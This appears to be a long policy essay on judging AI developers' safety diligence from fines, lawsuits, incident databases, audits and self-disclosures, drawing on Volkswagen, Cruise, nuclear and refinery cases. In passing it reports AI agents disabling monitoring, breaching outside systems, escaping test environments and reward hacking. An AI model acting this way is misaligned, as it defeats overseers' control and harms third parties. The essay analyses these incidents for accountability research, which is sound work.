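Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. California can therefore enforce only vague promises, because Anthropic's most detailed ones are voluntary. Anthropic says the framework largely evolved from practices it has followed for years, and that it covers sabotage and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company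 can describe its real practices without promising to continue them.

OpenAI now also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and a framework published in May. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53, but by July Nolan was describing it as voluntary. If SB 53 covers only the May framework, California can't use the law to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had already loosened the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

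A respectable argument for weakening a pledge like Anthropic's is that doing so might make the firm's risk assessments more honest. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But this is still an example of Goodhart's law, because a strict promise that depends on a test result gives the firm a reason to want a particular result.

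The retreat also makes Anthropic harder to hold to account, and Karnofsky's argument isn't a reason for the enforceable document to contain so little. Still, Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. The strength of a developer's enforceable promises may be weak evidence of how careful it is, so a clean record of keeping them may be weak evidence too.

### Volkswagen and Cruise

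No court appears to have established that a leading AI developer deliberately hid a safety failure. The car industry has two proven cases of false or incomplete reporting. In one, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven.

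For years, Volkswagen's clean emissions test results were worthless as evidence of how much its cars polluted on the road. The company gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that its software cheated the tests, and employees destroyed documents. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to charges including obstruction of justice and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

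Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, misreported an accident that happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

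A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, in addition to $1.5 million to the road safety regulator and $112,500 to a California agency. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials, not for the crash. The total was about one two-thousandth of Volkswagen's penalties, but the size of the penalties doesn't measure how dishonest each company was.

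Proven concealment is usually stronger evidence of carelessness than the failure it hides. Careful firms also have accidents, which is why a serious failure in the earlier example was only three times as likely at a careless firm. Suppose 2% of careful firms and 20% of careless ones would hide such a failure from regulators. Concealment then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and together with the failure it raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to about 97%. It also casts doubt on the firm's other reports, including the reassuring ones.

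California alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. OpenAI disputes this, and no court has decided the question. An incomplete answer to a regulator is not necessarily concealment. But if a court finds that OpenAI withheld evidence to hide what went wrong, that finding could reveal more about the company than the attack on Hugging Face did.

### Limits on gaming

One could argue that gaming won't get very far because too many people are watching. University researchers caught Volkswagen, and Hugging Face reported an intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Whistleblowers can expose what outsiders can't see, and false reports carry penalties. Developers also sometimes volunteer damaging facts. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta then cited this against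 the company in his lawsuit, according to the Associated Press.

SB 53 strengthens some of these checks by prohibiting developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, and from using contracts to silence them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. But the protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a whistleblower could alert the state without adding anything to the public record.

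SB 53's good-faith exception for misleading statements could protect a firm that relies on a plausible reading of ambiguous wording. The state also does not routinely check compliance. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

These checks catch lies much better than they prevent weak promises. A whistleblower can report that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but if the developer never promised to run it, there may be no violation to report. Independent audits would have the same limitation. As Gallagher points out, an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little.

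Gallagher wants an expert body to write minimum standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right standards. Until someone sets a common minimum, outsiders will have to read each developer's framework to know how much safety diligence a clean record under SB 53 reflects.

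## How regulators and researchers misread enforcement data

Regulators and researchers could misread enforcement data even if firms did nothing to shape their records. Datasets on AI developers are too new for anyone to have measured these errors properly, but studies of finance, nuclear power and oil refining describe them in detail.

### Four databases of financial misconduct

More than 150 papers on financial misconduct take their cases from one or more of four databases. The US Government Accountability Office and the company Audit Analytics each compiled a database of restatements, in which companies correct their published accounts. The third database lists shareholder class actions, and the fourth lists Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement releases that involve accountants.

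Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2017), in *Proxies and databases in financial misconduct research*, tested whether a researcher's choice of database matters. To check how much of each case a database had captured, they assembled the histories of 1,243 cases in which US authorities had penalised a firm for misrepresenting its finances. The histories contain 12,905 events, about ten per case, including press releases, news reports, lawsuits and regulatory decisions.

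It mattered a great deal. When they replaced the cases from one database with those from another, only 39% of results replicated, according to Karpoff's summary of the article. Chance would make some results differ even between equally good samples, but the databases also had four problems:

- Each covers only one type of event. On average, a database captured 14% to 26% of the information about a case, measured by its effect on share prices.
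- They record misconduct late, missing the first public revelation by an average of 109 to 1,008 days, depending on the database.
- Most of their entries are not about fraud. Judging by regulators' charges, 2.6% to 42.6% of entries were related to it.
- They omit, or effectively omit, 13% to 61% of the events they are supposed to include.

No database did well on all four. In an earlier version of the study, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (2014), the SEC releases had the fewest irrelevant entries but were very poor at showing when investors first learned of the misconduct. The class actions had the fewest omissions but captured the smallest share of the relevant announcements. Many researchers removed irrelevant cases by hand, but they tended to remove too many and keep mostly extreme ones.

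The benchmark is also biased because it contains only cases that the authorities pursued, so the omission rates don't include misconduct that nobody caught. Karpoff and colleagues cite research showing that the SEC's choice of cases depends partly on how close a firm is to an SEC office and on the career interests of the agency's lawyers.

All four problems probably affect data on AI developers, and narrow coverage may be the most serious. The attack on Hugging Face belongs in a database of incidents and, since California sued, in one of lawsuits, but it would not yet appear in a list of fines. Which firm ranks first also depends on the list. Anthropic comes first in Surfshark's count of penalties, while Alphabet comes first in *Whose Risks Count?*, which combines three incident databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted entries in one of those three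 databases by the company that deployed the system, and found Tesla first with 39 incidents and Facebook second with 36. These rankings could all be accurate, but because they put different firms first, they can't all show which firm is the most careless.

AI incident databases also date failures late. *Whose Risks Count?* found a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date in the database, among incidents that had both dates. For a quarter of them, the gap was at least 485 days. Fines can take even longer, as Italy's ChatGPT case showed.

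Many fines, lawsuits and complaints against AI developers are unrelated to safety, just as many financial restatements are unrelated to fraud. Surfshark's list is mostly about training data, so it is a poor sample of unsafe developers. Omissions are the hardest problem to assess because no one has compiled a reference list of AI failures to check against. Lists of large fines probably miss few, since authorities usually announce them, but no one knows what share of incidents goes unlisted.

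### When inspections seem to confirm a suspicion

Regulators have too few inspectors to visit every firm, so they often send them to firms where earlier visits found violations. This can be sensible, but more inspections will usually find more violations at any firm, so the new violations don't show that the regulator chose the right one.

Suppose a regulator makes a total of 100 inspections a year at two firms, A and B. The firms are equally careful, and each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a violation. In the first year, the regulator divides its inspections equally and by luck finds 12 violations at A and 8 at B. It then shifts three-quarters of its inspections to A, and from then on it finds the expected 15 violations a year at A and 5 at B.

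| Year | Inspections at A | Violations at A | Inspections at B | Violations at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 8 |
| 2 | 75 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 75 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

The first-year gap between A and B was weak evidence, because two identical firms would differ by at least that much nearly 40% of the time. After three years, A has more than twice as many violations as B, so the regulator may still feel that its suspicion was justified.

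The regulator could also miss a real change. If B became careless in year 4 and its chance of a violation per inspection doubled to 40%, the regulator would find about 10 violations in 25 inspections of B. It would still find about 15 in 75 inspections of A, so A would look worse even though B was breaking the rules twice as often.

Dividing violations by inspections removes most of the error in this example, giving 21% for A and 18% for B over the first three years. It works less well if inspectors search harder at firms they distrust. Detection-controlled estimation can sometimes correct for that, but only with data from many inspections. A simpler safeguard is for the regulator to choose some inspections at random, carry them out the same way everywhere, and compare firms using only those. It can then send its remaining inspectors wherever it likes.

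The US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission have both concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. If their requests for documents reveal further problems, that will be evidence about those two companies, but it won't show that Google or Meta has fewer problems.

### Regional differences in nuclear violations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has four regional offices that are supposed to apply the same rules to reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the findings these offices recorded from 2000 to 2012. Low-risk findings are those the NRC considered to have very little safety significance.

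| Region | Reactors | Low-risk findings per reactor | Low-risk findings per 1,000 inspection hours | More serious findings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 26 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 33 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 24 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 21 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Reactors in the West had 2.7 times as many low-risk findings as those in the Southeast, but the number of serious findings was only slightly higher. A ranking of reactors by total findings would have depended almost entirely on the low-risk ones.

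NRC officials suggested several reasons for the gap, and GAO checked them where it could:

- **Inspection time:** Inspectors spent about 17% more hours per reactor in the West, far too small a difference to explain the gap.
- **Age:** Officials said older reactors have more low-risk findings, but the West's reactors were younger, at 28 years on average compared with 33 in the Southeast.
- **Extra oversight:** Officials said that reactors under increased oversight get more scrutiny and therefore more findings. But the two regions' reactors had spent similar amounts of time under it.
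- **Ownership:** In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to companies running several plants, compared with 24% in the West. Such companies can share resources and lessons, so this may explain part of the gap.

Some NRC officials, including inspectors based at plants in the West, believed that the western office pursued low-risk findings more aggressively. Regional offices could also record several related problems as one finding or as separate findings.

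GAO itself used the wrong denominator when it reported that the West had more than 3.5 times as many low-risk findings as the Southeast "per 1,000 inspection hours per reactor". A rate per inspection hour already accounts for the number of reactors, because a region with more reactors also has more inspection hours. Dividing by reactors again makes a region with few of them look worse. The correct comparison is between 8.1 findings per 1,000 inspection hours in the West and 3.5 in the Southeast, a ratio of about 2.3.

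If a regional office recorded more findings, its plants could also receive more oversight later, which would lead to still more findings. When a plant had four findings in a year with the same contributing cause, and the NRC was concerned about the plant's progress in fixing them, the agency generally declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue", which brought additional oversight. It did this for 12 of the 14 plants in the West at some point between 2001 and 2012, but for only 7 of the 18 in the Southeast.

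The NRC (2013) agreed to investigate the differences, but told Congress that its existing oversight was "reliable and effective". It then had staff from headquarters and all four regions assess performance deficiencies using its guidance. According to GAO's follow-up, the NRC confirmed in a December 2014 analysis that the regions applied some of the guidance differently, and suggested standardised training and changes to procedures. Differences in how inspectors applied the guidance therefore caused some of the gap, though it is unclear how much.

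NRC officials said the regions were more consistent about serious findings because these received much more review, including from headquarters. Serious findings are therefore easier to compare, but there were only 257 of them in 13 years, so comparisons between individual reactors would be unreliable.

Comparisons between AI developers are most reliable when the same office has examined all the developers. The EU's AI Office could provide such comparisons under the AI Act. European data protection fines are harder to compare because different national authorities lead the investigations of different companies.

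### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates such accidents, recommended that BP set up an independent panel. BP did so under former secretary of state James Baker, and the panel examined all five of the company's US refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

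The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and equipment failures that can lead to a major fire or explosion. BP had measured process safety mainly by its injury rates, which were improving, and wrongly concluded that process safety was acceptable. The panel found serious deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries.

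The injury rates were useful for their original purpose, and the panel considered BP's management of personal safety relatively effective. BP also tracked some data relevant to process safety, but it apparently did not understand or accept what the data indicated about the risk of a major accident. The panel also thought BP's systems probably led to underreporting of near misses. The panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, so its report doesn't show that BP would have prevented the disaster by using better metrics.

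Observers of AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a fall in everyday harms to users as evidence that severe risks are under control. For example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm improved greatly during 2025, but OpenAI's models still attacked Hugging Face the following year. The improvement may well have been real, but it had little to do with how well OpenAI contained its models.

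The comparison with BP has limits. A worker's fall and a refinery explosion usually have different physical causes, but the same AI model can cause both small and severe harms. If a model often deletes files after a user has told it not to, it may also ignore the limits of a test environment. Some everyday failures are therefore probably better evidence about severe risks than BP's injury rates were about explosions. Bad medical advice is less likely to be useful evidence about severe risks.

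Refinery engineers know many of the warning signs of an explosion, such as leaks and corrosion, and can count them. AI developers know less about which small failures come before large ones, and some severe risks depend on people deliberately looking for weaknesses. BP also had injury rates for its workforce, whereas nobody has a comparable count of harms to chatbot users.

### How the news selects AI incidents

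Researchers rely on public incident databases, which take most of their entries from the news. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record and pass it on. The report must then be collected for the database and judged to be within its scope.

Small differences at each filter compound. If one kind of incident has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, about 53% of such incidents will reach the database. If another kind has a 70% chance each time, only about 12% will. The first kind will seem about 4.5 times as common, even if both happen equally often.

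A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States is more likely to appear in an incident database than a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favour surprising or controversial events, and that the AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections, draws almost exclusively on English-language reports. Gradual harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report.

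The databases' methods also distort the data. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named volunteers supplied 84% of the submissions to the AI Incident Database, and most of those who described their methods submitted stories they happened to come across. The OECD's larger database uses software to group news articles about the same event. The software processes only four days of news at a time, so it may record later coverage as a new incident.

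Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD database for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and articles about general trends, they were left with one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The unfiltered search had returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent increase of nearly tenfold.

Changes in media interest can also distort trends. Trout and colleagues point out that reports increase when AI attracts attention, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect underreporting has the larger effect. If so, failures could be increasing even when the number of reports is stable.

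Rankings of developers are even less reliable, because news reports often don't identify the company involved. *Whose Risks Count?* classifies 3,828 incidents as malicious use of AI, and in 45% of them no company is named as having provided or deployed the system. News coverage is also skewed toward failures that the public can see.

### Rules for using the data

Anyone comparing counts should divide incidents by exposure and inspection findings by inspection hours. If the denominator is secret, as OpenAI's number of test runs is, the count can't be used to rank developers.

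A dataset should also record allegations separately from findings. Most shareholder class actions allege fraud, but in the 2014 version of the Karpoff study, about 90% of them did not lead to fraud charges by the authorities. Some of those claims may still have been true, since the authorities can't pursue every fraud. But a researcher who counts allegations will find about ten times as much fraud as one who counts charges. For AI developers, it makes sense to analyse the findings alone first, then add the allegations. There are hardly any findings about testing or security so far, so most developers' diligence should be recorded as unknown rather than good.

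Records should list the date each failure happened and, in a separate column, the date of publication. *Whose Risks Count?* examined whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before an incident of that type. When incidents were dated by their database entry instead of the start of the harm, companies seemed to have given advance warning of another 106 incidents, though those warnings came after the harm had begun. Someone studying safety could similarly give a developer credit for a safeguard that it added only after a failure.

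Researchers should repeat their analysis with a second source that selects cases differently. Two news-based databases are a weak check on each other because their coverage overlaps. Penalty records and incident records differ more in how they select cases, so a ranking of developers that appeared in both would deserve more trust.

Securities filings are a possible second source, since companies can be liable for misleading statements in them, but a new AI risk warning in a filing is weak evidence that something has gone wrong at the company. *Whose Risks Count?* identified 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year after the company had an incident of that type, and 94% date from 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

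## Which records are informative, and what to check them against

Some kinds of record can reveal a lot about a firm's care and others almost nothing, even when correctly dated and adjusted for exposure. The table grades seven kinds. A likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence of carelessness, and the fourth column shows how likely an observer would think it that the firm is careless after seeing the record, having started at 50%.

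| Record | Points towards | Rough likelihood ratio | Probability of carelessness | What would reverse the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finding about internal conduct, such as skipped tests | Carelessness, strongly | 10 | 91% | The finding is that the firm's precautions were sound |
| Proved concealment | Carelessness, strongly | 10, on top of the failure itself | 91% | Managers caught their own staff hiding it and reported them |
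| Repeated failures of one kind after a warning | Carelessness, fairly strongly | 5 to 9 | 83–90% | The firm found the repeats only because it had begun to search much harder |
| A settlement without admission | Carelessness, weakly | 1 to 2 | 50–67% | Careful firms compensate victims early, while careless ones fight every claim |
| A bare allegation | Carelessness, weakly | 1 to 1.5 | 50–60% | It relies on facts that the firm disclosed and its competitors kept quiet |
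| An unrelated fine | Carelessness, barely | 1 to 1.5 | 50–60% | Such fines fall mainly on large firms, which also have more safety staff |
| A clean record | Care, barely | 0.95 to 1 | 49–50% | Competitors with the same problem report failures, and the firm won't say whether it looked |

These ratios are rough judgements. The malpractice studies and the worked examples suggest their general size, but nobody has measured them for AI developers.

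A finding about internal conduct ranks highest because it doesn't depend on carelessness having caused a failure and the failure having caused harm. If a court establishes that nobody read the monitoring alerts, that is a lapse in care whether or not anyone got hurt. The ratio is still only about 10, because careful firms have lapses too and a finding covers only one part of the firm. Concealment, as in the Cruise case, also makes the firm's other reports less credible.

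Two unrelated failures with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 9. Repeated failures of the same kind often share a cause, which lowers the combined ratio, but it rises again if the firm was warned and had time to act but didn't.

Most public records on AI developers fall in the last four rows. If a firm has a settlement, an allegation and an unrelated fine, all independent and each with a likelihood ratio in the middle of its range, the combined ratio is about 2.3. That raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 70%, a much smaller increase than one solid finding would produce.

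### Judging a firm by its response

Whether a firm suffers a failure depends partly on luck. By the time it responds, it knows at least some of what happened and can choose what to do, so its response should be more reliable evidence of its care than the failure itself. An observer can ask how quickly the firm acted, how much it disclosed, whether it found and fixed the cause, and whether the failure happened again.

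OpenAI's agent breached an Australian government health portal. The breach may have been partly bad luck, but OpenAI chose to delay reporting it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after discovering the breach, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

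A company's disclosure of a safety lapse can be evidence both for and against its diligence. Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these had not been running on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the company's latest risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Missing it for that long is evidence of weak checks. But the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favor, because no fine or lawsuit brought the lapse to light and outsiders would probably never have found it.

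Anthropic did more than fix the faulty connection after the summer's testing incidents. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* describes what the company published on 31 August. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. It added a classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the test and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testing companies to check their environments before each evaluation and monitor the models in real time.

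Anthropic then examined whether its own training was partly to blame. Some training tasks let a model earn a high score without doing the work, and researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed it. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack outside systems and avoid monitoring. It had done nothing comparable before this training. A firm that only wanted to look responsive would be unlikely to run an experiment that could incriminate its training methods. The same account also contains evidence against Anthropic, since a review in April had found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the training environments the company was using.

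It will take longer to establish whether the repairs worked. In October Anthropic disclosed further misconduct by models on real websites, including exploiting server flaws and bypassing limits on data access. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the company then restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. These cases count as a recurrence only if they happened after the August repairs, and the disclosure date doesn't show whether they did.

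A few months without an incident would not prove much either. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs. By the rule of three, it would take about 141,000 comparable runs without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had at least halved. This calculation generously assumes that the runs are independent and that the old rate is exact.

The main objection to judging firms by their responses is that some failures can't be repaired. A developer that responds very well to the theft of its model weights has still lost them. Prevention is most of what matters for such failures, and good conduct after small incidents is only indirect evidence of prevention.

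A firm can also stage its response to an incident, so a response is good evidence of care only if it requires a sacrifice that a careless firm would be unwilling to make. Suppose 95% of careful firms and 90% of careless ones would apologise after an embarrassing incident. A careless firm is then 0.95 times as likely to apologise as a careful one, so an apology is nearly worthless as evidence of care. If 30% of careful firms but only 5% of careless ones would delay a profitable product for months, the ratio for a delay is about 0.17, and seeing one lowers the probability of carelessness from 50% to 14%.

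*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a public exchange about Anthropic's record between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin's criticisms included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the hacking incidents were best explained by the misconfigured test environment, a position it later walked back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, but listed costly decisions it had made, such as withholding its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 while it built stronger cyber safeguards, and keeping biology filters so strict that competitors use them as a selling point. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

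For common, limited failures, the firm's response probably deserves more weight than the failure, provided somebody outside the firm can check it. After Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside the institute's independent report, so readers could compare the two accounts.

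### What METR found in Anthropic's unpublished report

The best way to test a proxy for safety diligence is to compare it with the diligence itself. Outsiders can almost never do this, but METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report comes fairly close. The report covered February to July 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic let METR read the internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out.

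Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

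A headline that METR had endorsed Anthropic's rating would be accurate but would be weak evidence of diligence, because a careless firm with a weak model also poses a low risk of catastrophe. A rating that is low because the model's abilities are limited will stop being justified as models improve, whereas good monitoring might have kept the risk low for longer.

The finding about monitoring is more useful here because it shows the direction of the gap between public evidence and internal practice. The public evidence made the developer with the highest grade in the AI Safety Index look better than it was. This is one review of one company, so it doesn't establish how much to discount public evidence about other developers. The gap could be larger elsewhere, since a developer that shows its internal report to critics may have less to hide than one that doesn't.

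The review may understate the gap at Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. They read a fuller description of the monitoring but did not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

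METR had much better access for its next review, which concerned the risk that AI systems take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

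Outsiders can't fully check the data behind that work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR could at least disclose when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, so readers know that something is missing, which they usually don't with a developer's own report.

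Reviews of this kind can also compare firms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was only a pilot, but one evaluator asked all four companies about the same danger over the same month. Enforcement records rarely allow such a comparison, since each case has its own plaintiff, law and timetable.

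### What audits would add

METR sees what a developer agrees to show it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more regular system, in which independent experts would verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. Auditors could interview staff and would have secure access to non-public information such as model internals, training processes, records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power. They would examine the whole organisation, including models that only employees use. A lawsuit, by contrast, usually begins with one harm and examines the conduct that led to it.

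Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, which differ in how much they rely on trust. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the organisation. They recommend the first level for advanced developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

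A clean result from a good audit would be informative. Suppose auditors find serious faults at 80% of careless firms and wrongly report them at 10% of careful ones. A careless firm is then 0.22 times as likely as a careful one to get a clean audit (0.2/0.9), so a clean audit lowers the probability of carelessness from 50% to 18%, whereas a year without an enforcement record lowered it only to 49%.

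That benefit shrinks quickly if the firm controls the terms:

| Terms of the audit | Chance of a clean report if careful | Chance of a clean report if careless | Probability of carelessness after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor sets the scope | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| The firm's choice of scope halves the auditor's chance of finding its faults | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| The firm hires three auditors and can publish just one report | 99.9% | 49% | 33% |

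The last row assumes that the auditors' errors are independent. A firm with the right to veto publication doesn't need three auditors to mislead people, because it can withhold a single bad report. If outsiders know that it has this right, they should treat a missing report as a warning.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing auditors who will go easy on them. They also want financial ties to be disclosed and people to wait before moving between companies and auditors. They want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to the model can make a finding misleading within days.

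METR's situation shows why independence needs formal rules. It takes no money from AI developers, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. Mother Jones reports that a co-author of METR's study at Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR's rules would now require that person to step aside.

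Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge both the evidence and the investigators.

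Her objection is strongest for claims about how dangerous a model is. It is weaker for questions about diligence, many of which are ordinary. An auditor can find out whether the biological weapons filters were running, or who received the alerts last weekend, without a mature science of AI risk.

### Protecting firms that report themselves

A firm that invites an audit may produce evidence that opponents later use against it in court. One remedy is to reduce penalties for firms that find, disclose and fix their own violations.

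Suppose a developer finds a failure that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering, and it cares only about the fine. Keeping quiet costs it 20% of the fine on average, so it will report itself only for a discount of more than 80%. If regulators triple the fine for concealment, the expected cost of keeping quiet rises to 60% of the original fine, and any discount above 40% is enough. Leniency for self-reporting and harsh treatment of concealment therefore work best together.

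Other regulators do something similar. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The policy excludes repeat violations, which limits abuse.

Leniency should not stop victims from claiming compensation. Brundage and colleagues raise a similar concern about "safe harbours", legal protections for people who audit or research AI safety in good faith. They recommend making these protections conditional on good practice and designing them to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

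If leniency made self-reporting common, databases would need to mark which entries came from the firm itself, or careful firms would look worse.

### Scoring companies on their promises

Researchers can also check whether firms kept their promises, instead of using the enforcement record. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts or limits access to its model weights. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator.

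The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

This proxy is better than fines in that its content is relevant to safety, but it counts missing evidence as failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof, and that it may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

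A zero for weight security is weak evidence of poor security, because companies have reason to keep their security measures secret. If 30% of companies with good security and 10% of those with poor security publish enough to score above zero, a zero has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and raises the probability of poor security from 50% to 56%. A low score on public testing results is stronger evidence against a company, because it has less reason to keep those results secret.

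High scores can mislead as well. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company can contain a model during a dangerous test, so OpenAI's first place was no evidence that it could prevent the failure that let its models attack Hugging Face. The researchers also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the companies controlled the evidence. This made the comparison fairer but left out the sources most likely to contradict a company's account.

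### Whistleblowers and compulsory reports

Employees can describe what a company leaves out. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as joining "a parade of former colleagues" from OpenAI and other leading developers.

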